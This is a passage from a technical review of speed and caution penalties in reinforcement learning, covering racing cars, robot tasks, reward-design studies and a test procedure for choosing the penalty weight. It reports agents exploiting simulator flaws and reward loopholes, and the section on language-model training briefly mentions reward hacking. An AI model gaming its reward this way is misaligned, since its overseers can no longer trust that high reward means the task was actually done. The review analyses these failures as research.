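| Not predicted by the model | 10, 5 | 10, 4 | Safe (15 against 14) |

If the model is right, the agent never reaches the junction by the unpredicted route, so its plan for arriving that way matters only in the worst case, where the safe action is best. An agent that finds itself somewhere the model ruled out has learned that the model is wrong and should become more careful, just as a driver should slow down after an unexpected skid. A penalty on current speed alone cannot produce this behaviour, because the penalty for a given speed is the same before and after the skid. Xu and Mannor conclude that finding the best compromise is in general intractable when transitions are uncertain.

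### Lap times on real cars

In racing, lap times measure the performance lost to caution, because a car that drives below its limit immediately loses time. *RLPP* (Ghignone, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared controllers on a real one-tenth-scale car. It tuned each controller to lap as fast as it could while still completing ten laps in a row without hitting the track boundary.

Their own controller adds a learned correction to pure pursuit, a classical method that steers towards a point further along a planned line. They trained the correction in a simulator and had to shrink it to 55% of its trained size before the real car could complete ten laps. The average lap then took 13.60 seconds, against 14.35 for pure pursuit alone. Two classical controllers that include a model of the tyres were about 7% faster still.

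A policy that had learned the whole task in simulation did much worse. It could not complete a lap until the researchers cut its speed commands by a similar factor, and even then it never completed ten. Slowing a policy down after training evidently differs from training it to drive slowly. Its steering may still suit the speeds it trained at, and a lower speed does not correct what it learned about the tyres in simulation.

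Factors other than caution contribute to the 7% gap, so it does not cleanly measure the effect of caution. Ghignone and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the classical controllers' knowledge of the tyres, which lets them follow the planned line more closely and at higher speed. Part of the gap also comes from a poor simulator, because the car could not safely use the full correction it had learned.

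Hildisch, Ghignone and colleagues (2025), in *Drive Fast, Learn Faster*, avoided that loss of speed by training on the car itself. They describe earlier learned controllers on real cars as consistently slower than the best classical ones. Their controller learned a correction to MAP, one of the two tyre-aware methods, within a single battery charge of 20 to 33 minutes. Its best lap took 9.26 seconds, against 10.41 for MAP alone. It also beat MAP when trained afresh on more slippery tyres and on a second track. So learned controllers are not inherently slow, and much of the earlier deficit probably came from the simulators.

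But the learned controller, though faster, had less margin for error. MAP drove 20 laps in every condition without leaving the track, while the learned controller left it up to five times, mostly by clipping corners, before completing 20 clean laps. When Hildisch and colleagues moved policies from the first track to the second without further training, one of the three beat MAP after a single collision. The other two were so unstable that the researchers stopped the runs. After one more battery charge of training on the new track, the policies averaged 7.93 seconds a lap, compared with 8.62 for MAP.

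This looks like a trade-off between speed on a known track and reliability on a new one. The drone generalist, by contrast, favoured reliability. Its laps were about 18% longer than those of specialists that could not fly unseen tracks. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a speed penalty, but both give a rough idea of the size of the trade-off. Adding a tenth or a fifth to the lap time is worthwhile if it prevents a crash, but it is far too much in a race on a familiar track.

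### Agents that stop trying

A heavy penalty can slow an agent down or even make it give up on the task. In *Trajectory First*, Braun, Auddy and Toussaint (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button inside a box. The arm earned reward for pushing the button down and lost some for touching any other part of the box. When they raised the collision penalty sharply, policies trained with an existing method called Domino avoided the box altogether, and their returns fell to nearly zero.

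Pressing the button was still the better strategy under the raised penalty, but the penalty had stopped the ordinary method from discovering it. Braun and colleagues' own method first searches for whole movements that work and then trains policies from those examples. All of its policies pressed the button and earned much higher returns than the idle ones, although lower than before the increase.

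Suppose, for example, that each attempt either presses the button, which earns 10 points, or hits the box, which incurs a penalty. A beginner hits the box in nine attempts out of ten, and a skilled arm in one out of ten. With a penalty of 1, an attempt is worth 0.1 points on average to the beginner and 8.9 to the skilled arm. With a penalty of 5, it is worth −3.5 to the beginner and 8.5 to the skilled arm. The beginner then does better by staying away, so it never learns the skill that would make an attempt worthwhile.

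Even the normal penalty can have this effect if the agent explores clumsily. One comparison method in the same study explores by adding noise to the policy's network. The arms hit the box so often during exploration that the final policies tended to leave the button alone.

Freezing can therefore have two causes that look the same from outside. On the bend, a linear speed penalty with λ above 1 makes standing still the best policy, and only a smaller or differently shaped penalty will help. In the button task, standing still is only a local optimum, and better starting examples solve the problem without changing the reward.

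A third remedy is to penalise inactivity as well. In *FastRLAP*, Stachowicz, Bhorkar and colleagues (2023) trained a small car directly on real courses. They rewarded it for speed towards the next checkpoint and penalised it for collisions and for getting stuck, defined as failing to move while applying throttle. On a tight indoor course, its best lap took 10.9 seconds, compared with 17 for the slow demonstration lap it started from and 7.3 for an expert human driver watching from outside the car. They did not test the reward without the penalty for getting stuck, so it is unclear how much that penalty helped, especially as the reward for speed already gave the car a reason to move.

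Penalising inactivity can create a new problem if a crash ends the episode. Once every available behaviour loses reward, the agent may do best to crash quickly, the danger behind Farama's ban on negative rewards. Suppose the best the agent can do is lose c points per step, indefinitely, while a crash costs C points once and ends the episode. Carrying on is worth −c/(1 − γ), so crashing at once is better whenever

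C < c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99 and a loss of 0.05 per step, crashing is the better choice if the crash penalty is below 5. The car in FastRLAP could not end the run by crashing, because a scripted routine backed it away from the obstacle and let it continue.

### Dangers that slowing down does not reduce

In traffic, the risk often depends on the difference between two cars' speeds. A driver who comes up behind a slower car at a relative speed Δv, reacts after a time ρ and brakes at a rate b needs a gap of

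Δv · ρ + Δv² / (2b)

to avoid hitting it. Take traffic moving at 30 m/s, a reaction time of 1 second and braking at 4 m/s². If the car ahead drives at 28 m/s, the gap must be 2.5 metres. If a speed penalty has taught it to drive at 20 m/s, the gap must be 22.5 metres, and many more cars will have to overtake it.

Penalising absolute speed makes this danger worse, but penalising short gaps or relative speed does not. Evidence from simulated traffic weakly supports this. Distelzweig and colleagues' cautious driving style caused slightly more collisions than the normal one, and V-Max's replayed traffic puts slow cars at a disadvantage.

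A change in appearance is a different kind of danger. Suppose a car's policy recognises pedestrians by a contrast that disappears at dusk. The speed penalty is the same whether the policy relies on that contrast or on the pedestrian's shape, so, as with wrong goals, it cannot favour the more reliable cue. A slower car does less damage when it hits someone. It also receives more camera images before it reaches the pedestrian, but these help only if the policy recognises the pedestrian in some of them.

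Changing what the policy observes is a more direct remedy. For example, depth measurements differ much less between simulator and reality than camera images do, which is one reason the racing robot uses them.

### The robot that learned to explore by racing

The clearest case against cautious rewards is *Mobile Robot Exploration Without Maps via Out-of-Distribution Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sivashangaran, Khairnar and Eskandarian, 2025). They wanted a small wheeled robot to explore unfamiliar places without a map. They trained it to race around a simulated track, rather than among obstacles, with bends of many sizes in both directions. The policy received 170 distance measurements covering 120 degrees ahead and set the throttle and steering. Touching the edge of the track ended the episode.

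They first tried shaped rewards, which paid for throttle and subtracted penalties for collisions and for being near the edge. The resulting policies kept too far from the walls, lapped slowly and overfitted in a way that limited exploration. The reward that worked best was simply the square of the throttle T, a number between 0 and 1:

R = T²

The racing policy's reward contained no penalty. The researchers then placed the policy in a simulated 50-by-50-metre area full of trees and boulders, where it had never trained. The other two policies in the table trained in that area, with a shaped reward designed for exploration.

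| Learning algorithm | Trained in | Reward | Training samples | Area explored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Racetrack | Squared throttle | 20 million | 88% |
| SAC | Test area | Shaped | 60 million | 52% |
| PPO | Test area | Shaped | 60 million | 8% |

The table shows an enormous difference between the two PPO policies, but they were trained in different environments as well as with different rewards, so it does not show how much the reward contributed. The PPO policy trained in the test area drove in circles, even though its reward penalised excessive steering. On the racetrack, circling would have led it into a wall. Sivashangaran and colleagues also made a comparison that changed only the reward, but they describe the outcome without giving figures. The claim that wall penalties cause overfitting therefore rests on their observation of the policies.

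On the real robot, the squared-throttle policy failed. It zig-zagged, because in simulation it had learned to flick the steering rapidly from side to side, which exploited flaws in the physics engine and was impossible with real sensors and motors. The researchers changed the reward to

R = 5T², or −2 if the steering has just swung from one extreme to the other

The penalty did not lengthen training or change performance in simulation. The policy now worked on the real robot, although the researchers had neither randomised the simulator nor modelled its noise. It drove among boulders and plant pots in a laboratory, passed between thin tree trunks in a forest and avoided pedestrians. These were demonstrations without success rates, and the robot moved at only 1 m/s in the pedestrian tests, so they are weak evidence about fast driving on a slippery surface.

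The two findings are easier to reconcile once we see that the original reward, T², already penalises crashes heavily, even though it has no explicit crash term. With the discount factor of 0.99, driving at full throttle forever earns a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and a crash forfeits all of it by ending the episode. However, T² includes no penalty for being close to a wall.

The penalty for being close to a wall taught the robot a habit that suited the width of the training track. Being close to a wall is harmless in itself, and a robot in a new place may have to squeeze through a narrow gap. The penalty on sudden steering reversals, by contrast, removed a behaviour that the robot rarely needs anywhere and that worked only in the simulator, which misrepresents its effects.

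This explanation must also fit the finding by Abouelazm and colleagues that a penalty on short gaps reduced collisions at unfamiliar intersections. Their desired gap grew with speed, and the penalty was almost zero beyond it, so a slow car could still pass close to an obstacle. Their car also had to avoid other moving vehicles, which are less predictable than walls. The two results probably differ because the gap penalty matched a real danger better than the wall penalty did, but without figures for the wall penalty this is a guess.

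Sivashangaran and colleagues also saw excessive caution when they trained on the racetrack with SAC, an algorithm that adds an entropy bonus for varied actions. The policy kept well away from the edges and never found the fastest line, presumably because a car that steers partly at random needs more room. They judged that it had learned to handle space less well than the PPO policy. The entropy bonus had helped a robot arm cope with a moved hole, but here it apparently made generalisation worse.

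### Training without the noise

Training in an easier environment sometimes prepares a policy better for difficult conditions, although designers often make training harder for that purpose. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) named this result after a tennis player who learns the strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

The experiments used 60 variants of simplified versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout. Each noisy variant added small random amounts to the probabilities of moving from one state to another, so a ghost might occasionally jump to a square it could not normally reach. One agent trained and was tested in the noisy game, while another trained in the clean game and was tested in the noisy one. Each result averages 500 agents, trained for 1,000 episodes with simple algorithms that store a value for every state and action.

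In many variants of all three games, agents trained in the clean game scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in the noisy game itself. The advantage lasted until the scores levelled off. It also appeared with more meaningful changes, such as when agents trained with randomly moving ghosts and then faced ghosts that could teleport.

This cannot happen with perfect learning, because the best policy for the noisy game is by definition at least as good there as any other. The noise must have made learning less effective. Bono and colleagues compared the state-action pairs that the two agents had tried. When both had explored nearly the same pairs, the agent trained without noise tended to match or beat the other. When their experience differed a lot, as in one Pac-Man maze, the agent trained with noise did better. Training without noise is therefore an advantage only if it takes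 the agent through the situations that will matter later.

No agent in this study had a cautious reward, but the result is relevant to the drawbacks of caution in two ways. First, domain randomisation also adds variation to training, and the policy may learn less from it than the designer hopes. Second, a penalty can interfere with learning too, as it did for the arm that never pressed the button. But the games are small, and Bono and colleagues leave open whether the effect extends to deep reinforcement learning or to real environments.

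### Penalising drift in language models

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often use a penalty with a similar purpose. They subtract β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) from the reward for an answer y, where π(y) is its probability under the model in training, π₀(y) its probability under the starting model, and β the penalty weight. An answer that has become twice as likely loses about 0.69β. The penalty is meant to stop the model from drifting into behaviour that earns more reward than it deserves, and narrow training carries a similar risk. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 2,000 closely related problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, each less similar to the training problems than the last. The larger model gained 7.25 percentage points on the most similar set and lost 2.5 on the least similar, while the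 smaller one went from a gain of 2.25 to a loss of 3.75. The losses are only two or three problems out of 80, so the steady decline across the sets is better evidence than the final figures. Chen and colleagues varied β only in a separate test, where models trained on a benchmark's training questions scored almost as well as models trained on its test questions, whatever the weight. Their results therefore don't show whether the penalty improves the true quality of answers or only slows the drift. A similar penalty used by Liu and colleagues improved worst-case rewards, but in traffic and pandemic simulations. Comparing penalised and unpenalised language models that have drifted equally far from the start would help answer the question. If their answers are equally good, stopping training earlier would work as well as the penalty.

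## Choosing the penalty and checking that it works

Designers usually choose the weight of a speed penalty by training a policy, watching what it does, adjusting the reward and training again. A reward chosen this way may suit only the learning algorithm and conditions used for tuning. Designers can catch some mistakes with simple arithmetic before any training, but others show up only in conditions that were not used for tuning.

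### Rewards that suit one learning algorithm

Booth, Knox and colleagues studied the problem with a small game in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. An agent moves around a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The task metric is the number of steps, out of 200, in which the agent is not hungry. The training reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not hungry and thirsty or not thirsty.

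They tried 5,196 such rewards with Q-learning, a simple algorithm, training ten agents on each. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm, trained again and compared the two rankings of the rewards, using a rank correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was 0.07 between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8, and 0.11 between two learning rates. In 1,000 further training runs per setting, one reward produced about 94,000 hunger-free steps over the whole of training with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99. A comparison of 107 rewards across four algorithms gave correlations between −0.08 and 0.25.

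These correlations probably overstate the problem. With only ten agents per reward, chance differences lower them. The score also counts every step of training, so a reward that leads slowly to a good policy ranks low. Even so, a λ tuned with one algorithm and discount factor needs checking before anyone uses it with a different algorithm or discount factor.

Booth and colleagues also gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, more than half of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the same game. In the easiest layouts, with food and water in neighbouring corners, the policy that earned the most reward also did best on the task metric for 83% of the final rewards. With food and water in opposite corners, this was true for only 47%. One participant's reward had over-specialised to the easy layouts. It gave 0.5 points per step for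 being hungry but not thirsty, and 1 point for being neither. Fetching food is worthwhile under this reward when the food is close, but when it is far away, the agent earns the most by staying by the water and collecting 0.5 points per step.

Most participants (83%) set the reward values by judging how good each situation was, and often overlooked that rewards add up over time. The same mistake is easy to make with a speed penalty. A penalty of 0.02 per step looks negligible next to a crash penalty of 10, but at ten steps per second it adds up to 12 in a minute.

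The researchers also looked for overfitting to the algorithm among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried and dropped a reward that did much better than their final one with at least one of three standard algorithms. The researchers did not retest the rewards with each participant's own algorithm and settings, so the result shows that the final rewards often transferred poorly to other algorithms, but not that they were the best choice for the set-ups they were tuned in.

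### The crash rate implied by a reward

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks that a designer can apply to a reward. Four of them can establish that it is faulty:

- looking for shaping that may change the best policy;
- comparing the returns of two trips with people's preference between them;
- calculating the crash rate at which driving is still worth more than staying parked;
- looking for loopholes in what trained policies do.

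The other four are warnings about missing outcomes, outcomes that the reward counts twice, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the task. Cautious rewards are particularly prone to double counting. For example, if a reward penalises both speed and short gaps, and the required gap grows with speed, it penalises fast driving near obstacles twice.

Knox and colleagues used nine published driving rewards to compare a car that crashes halfway through its trip with one that never sets off. Seven of the rewards gave the crashing car the higher return. One of the two exceptions, from a study of crossing an intersection, subtracts 0.01 for each 0.2-second step and 10 for a collision, and adds 1 for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful crossing takes 4 seconds.

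| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Car crosses safely | 20 | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 |
| Car stays parked until time runs out | 100 | −1 |
| Car crashes halfway | 10 | −10 − 0.1 = −10.1 |

If a share q of trips ends in a crash, the average return from driving is 0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q. This equals the parked car's −1 when q = 1.8/10.9, or 16.5%, so driving earns a higher average return than staying parked even if almost one trip in six ends in a crash. Each crossing is about 20 metres long, so this means one crash every 110 metres.

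A trained policy may crash much less often than this limit allows, because each crash it avoids still raises its return. But the limit shows how little the reward discourages driving by a policy that is not yet safe. Even the strictest of the nine rewards favoured driving at 2,000 times the estimated crash rate per kilometre of drunk 16- and 17-year-old drivers in the United States. This comparison rests on assumed speeds and trip lengths, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game.

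The same sum can set the crash penalty. With a penalty of C instead of 10, the limit is

q = 1.8 / (C + 0.9)

C has to be about 18,000 to lower it to one crash in 10,000 trips. An agent that faces such a penalty early in training may learn never to set off, like the robot arm that stopped reaching for its button. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small crash penalty and raising it to its full value as the policy improves.

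A speed penalty also lowers the limit. Suppose it subtracts 0.5 over a complete crossing and 0.25 over half of one. The safe crossing is then worth 0.3 and the crash −10.35, so q falls to 1.3/10.65, or 12%. The limit falls mainly because driving is worth less. If the speed penalty reaches 1.8 per crossing, even a faultless trip is worth no more than staying parked. Raising the crash penalty instead lowers the limit without reducing the value of a safe trip.

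Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward by trial and error when that reward also defines success. They accept such tuning for shaping terms that the designer keeps separate from the true reward. By this standard, a designer may tune λ freely as long as the task metric stays fixed.

### Choosing the weights by results in held-out conditions

Constrained training adjusts λ automatically to meet a limit in the training conditions. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces GERS, a method that instead adjusts the reward according to results in other conditions. It is meant for cases where the developer can run a policy in those conditions and learn its total score but cannot record what happened. Ordinary learning algorithms need such recordings, so they cannot train there.

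They tested GERS on four simulated machines: a pole balanced on a cart, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged "cheetah" and a four-legged "ant". The policy trains only with the normal physics. The training reward is the ordinary reward plus a weighted sum of everything the policy observes and does:

r(s, a) + ν₁φ₁ + ν₂φ₂ + …

Each φ is one observed quantity or one action, rescaled to a comparable size, and each weight ν lies between −5 and 5. For the walking machines, the observations include speed, so a negative weight on forward speed would be a speed penalty. The method works as follows:

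1. Train a policy on the ordinary reward for 30 million steps.
2. Draw 60 random sets of weights.
3. For each set, make a copy of the policy and train it for a further 81,920 steps on the adjusted reward.
4. Run each copy in 25 held-out conditions, four times in each, and record its average score on the ordinary reward.
5. Shift the random draw towards the sets of weights that scored best. An algorithm called CMA-ES does this, and also learns which weights should change together.
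6. Start the next round from the policy with the best score. Repeat for up to 100 rounds.

The held-out conditions scaled two physical properties, usually the mass of the torso and the friction of the floor, to between 0.1 and 3 times their normal values. The final test used 100 new conditions from the same range. For comparison, the researchers trained one set of policies with only the normal physics and another with domain randomisation over the normal and the 25 held-out conditions. The table gives average test scores over five training runs.

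| Machine | Plain training | Domain randomisation | GERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 527 | 907 | 927 |
| Hopper | 622 | 1,260 | 1,674 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,563 | 4,956 | 3,992 |
| Ant | 2,155 | 2,741 | 2,566 |

GERS scored higher than plain training on all four machines and about as well as domain randomisation overall. Usaratniwart and colleagues found no statistically significant difference after correcting for the number of comparisons, but with only five runs per method, their test could not have produced one. The smallest p-value a two-sided rank test can give with that many runs is 0.0079, which is above their corrected threshold of 0.00625. The comparison with plain training gave that minimum on both the pole and the hopper, where every GERS run beat every plain run. With six runs per method, a result this clear would have been significant.

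A more serious doubt is whether the adjusted reward caused the improvement. Over 100 rounds, GERS trains 6,000 short-lived policies and repeatedly keeps the one that does best in the held-out conditions. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that this selection alone may explain part of the gain. Running the same procedure with the ordinary reward throughout would test this. GERS also uses about 490 million training steps after the first stage, compared with 50 million for domain randomisation, although the randomised policies had stopped improving by then. The scores also don't show whether the chosen weights made the machines more cautious.

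The policies performed worse outside the range used to choose the weights. They still did well on most machines when one property rose above 3 times its normal value, but performance dropped sharply when both did. Testing one change at a time would have missed this weakness.

For a single speed penalty, the same idea takes much less computation. The designer trains policies with perhaps ten values of λ and keeps the value whose policy scores best on the task metric in held-out conditions.

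### Policies that take the penalty weight as an input

Choosing one λ in advance means driving as slowly on a dry road as on a wet one. Instead, one can train a single policy that receives the reward weights as an input, so that a user can change them later. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Nauman, Cygan and Abbeel, 2026) does this without collecting extra experience. During training, the agent always acts under the original weights, but the system stores each part of the reward, such as progress or effort, separately, so it can recalculate what the same experience would have earned under other weights. Half of each training batch uses the original weights. In one version of the method, the other half uses those weights after each is multiplied by a random factor between 0.25 and 4.

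In simulation, changing only this input made a cheetah run at different speeds, a hopper stand at different heights and a humanoid use more or less force. The agents adjusted their behaviour about as well as one that had collected experience under all the rewards. Training with varied weights also improved average performance on the original reward.

For a speed penalty, the method would make λ an adjustable input to the policy. The original reward must already contain a small penalty, because the method multiplies existing weights and a weight of zero would stay at zero. Nauman and colleagues also warn that the agent may not learn behaviour that rarely occurs under the original weights. A policy trained from a fast car's experience may therefore be poor at very slow driving. Nauman and colleagues' tests changed the reward but not the physics, so they do not show that a larger penalty helps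 on ice. In Distelzweig and colleagues' driving policy, which had a similar input, the cautious setting did not reduce collisions. A person or sensor must also recognise when to change λ.

### Sets of policies for different trade-offs

Multi-objective reinforcement learning scores speed, effort and stability separately and looks for a range of policies that balance them differently. The policies that cannot improve on one score without doing worse on another are Pareto-efficient, and they form the Pareto front. Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, measured how well such sets of policies perform under varied conditions.

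They rescale each score to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the volume that a front covers (an area when there are two scores). They then divide the volume for a set trained across many conditions by the volume for the best known front in one condition. A result of 1 means the general set offers trade-offs as good as the specialists'. The best of eight algorithms reached 0.66 in a simple moon-landing game, 0.56 with a hopper, 0.41 with a humanoid, 0.28 with a cheetah and 0.07 in Super Mario Bros. Current methods therefore lose many good trade-offs when conditions vary.

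The hopper results are also directly relevant to speed penalties. For three test conditions, the researchers reported which weights scored highest on the ordinary hopper reward, which is given mainly for moving forward without falling.

| Condition | Weight on forward speed | Weight on torso height | Weight on saving effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.84 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Slippery floor | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
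| Slippery floor, unbalanced body, low joint damping | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

On the normal floor, the best policy leaned forward and moved fast. On the slippery floor it stayed upright, and in the hardest condition it also avoided abrupt movements. Putting less weight on speed was associated with a better result even though speed still raised the score, which is the effect a cautious reward is supposed to have.

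But Teoh and colleagues identified these weights after running the policies in each condition, so the table shows that the set contained a suitable policy, not that anyone could have picked it beforehand. The policies had also trained with randomised physics, so caution supplemented varied training rather than replacing it. Several multi-objective methods beat an ordinary agent on the reward that agent was trained to maximise, even when the researchers took the best of equally many runs for both. This comparison still favours the multi-objective methods, because runs with different weights vary more than repeated runs of one policy.

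### Planning for what the designer might have meant

The methods above assume that the task metric is right. As Booth and colleagues describe it, inverse reward design treats the reward an expert wrote as evidence about the true goal and tries to infer that goal, rather than assuming the reward is right. They see their experiment as support for this approach, because many experts wrote rewards that were right in the easy layouts and wrong in the hard ones.

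Suppose a designer writes a reward for driving on asphalt and gravel, and never thinks about ice. The written reward gives no penalty for driving on ice, but a penalty of 10 would have led to the same behaviour in training, where there was no ice, so that behaviour can't show which penalty is right. A planner that considers both possibilities and guards against the worse one will take a slightly longer route to avoid the ice. This caution applies only to what the designer left open, whereas a speed penalty slows the car everywhere. However, the planner also avoids harmless new things, such as a freshly painted road, and it has to recognise ice as something new.

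Reward-robust training likewise prepares a policy for the worst reward in a set of plausible ones. In *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026) point out that these sets contain many duplicates, because rewards that differ only by a potential-based term rank all policies the same way. A search for the worst reward can waste computation moving between these duplicates.

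The method keeps one representative of each group of equivalent rewards. In theory, this doesn't change which policy has the best worst-case performance, so any gain comes from easier learning. In eight simulated tasks, the method raised the average score on the original reward by 9% to 38% with one standard form of robust training, and by 12% to 108% with another.

The researchers also trained policies on randomly shifted rewards, which sometimes favoured walking backwards. Policies trained with the new method lost less performance than the others, but with the largest shift, the two-legged walker still scored −188 on the original reward, compared with −260 for the standard method. Good policies score around 3,000 on this task, so both failed. All of these tests altered the reward or the target, not the physical conditions, so a policy that is robust to a misjudged speed penalty may still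 fail on a wet road.

### Learning the weights from comparisons

People often find it easier to judge which of two trips is better than to give either one a numerical rating. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses an expert's judgements of this kind to score a reward. If there are no ties, the score is the share of pairs that the reward ranks as the expert does, minus the share it ranks in the opposite order. The calculation needs only recorded trips, so a designer can rule out a bad λ before training anything.

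In a small study, 11 practitioners tuned eight reward weights for a moon-landing game. Policies trained on their rewards landed on the pad in 63% of trials when the practitioners could see this landing rate while tuning, and in 20% when they could not. The two groups had only six and five people, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

The researchers then had a program learn the weights, and tested the program in Gran Turismo 7. To obtain a timid driving style, they ranked 118 pairs of recorded races by measures such as collisions and overtaking attempts. The recordings covered 19 car models on one track, the Circuit de la Sarthe. The learned reward had no bonus for overtaking and a collision penalty of 2.4, compared with 0.5 in the default reward. They used the learned reward to train new policies for all 552 car models in the game. On the same track, these policies collided and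 went off course less often than policies trained on the default reward, but finished in worse positions.

The reward thus worked for hundreds of cars that were absent from the comparisons, which suggests that a well-chosen penalty weight can be reused to train later policies. This is not zero-shot transfer, because the policies trained with every car.

In the same study, less caution worked better in one case. From comparisons of lap times, the program learned to weight progress along the track at 7, compared with 1 in the default reward. The resulting policies averaged 270.7 seconds per lap instead of 276.0, and 1.2 incomplete laps instead of 5.0. A stronger incentive for speed therefore does not always make a policy less reliable. However, Muslimani and colleagues measured this with cars driving alone on the training track, so it is not evidence about unseen conditions.

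### A test procedure

A test of a speed penalty has to separate its effect from those of extra training, lucky selection and simply driving slowly. The following procedure does so:

1. Fix the task metric before training. Decide how bad a crash is compared with a slow trip or an unfinished one, and leave the speed penalty out of the score.
2. Divide the conditions into three groups, one for training, one for choosing λ and one for a single final test. Hold out whole kinds of change, such as new road layouts or unfamiliar drivers, as well as more extreme values of grip and mass. Include combinations of changes.
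3. Start with λ = 0, then double λ from a very small value until the policy stops moving. Add more values where the behaviour changes quickly.
4. Tune the learning rate and similar settings separately for each λ, with the same number of attempts.
5. Train about ten policies for each λ, from different random seeds.
6. Train policies with domain randomisation and with a plain speed cap, using the same amount of simulated experience. Choose the randomisation ranges and the cap in the same held-out conditions as λ.
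7. Report the results for every λ, in every group of conditions.

Testing eight values of λ with ten seeds each requires training 80 policies, before any tuning or comparison. A team that can't train that many can test fewer values, but it should not use fewer seeds, because five were too few for GERS to pass its own significance test.

The averaging method also matters. Teoh and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the best and worst quarters of the results. This gives a stable comparison of typical performance, but it can hide the failures a safety test is meant to find. If two out of ten policies crash constantly, both may fall in the discarded worst quarter. The worst result for each λ should therefore be reported alongside the average.

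Comparing the penalty with a speed cap shows whether the penalty does more than slow the car down. On the single bend, a cap of 14.0 m/s does as well as the best speed penalty. In traffic, a penalty that depends on nearby obstacles should do better than a cap, because it still lets the car drive fast on an empty road. The cap has to apply during training as well as in the test, because slowing down a policy already trained to race did not make it reliable.

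To compare the penalty fairly with domain randomisation, the team can train the randomised policies on the conditions used to choose λ, so that both methods use the same information, as in the GERS comparison. To check whether the penalty's advantage comes only from picking the best of many policies, the team can also train as many policies without a penalty as it trained in the whole sweep, and pick the one that does best in the held-out conditions.

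The full curve shows how much room for error there is. In the bend example with a crash scored at −50, lowering λ from 0.036 to 0.035 reduced the test score by 6 points, while raising λ to 0.04 reduced the score by only 1.4. A designer who sees this would probably choose 0.04, because setting λ too low is much worse than setting it too high.
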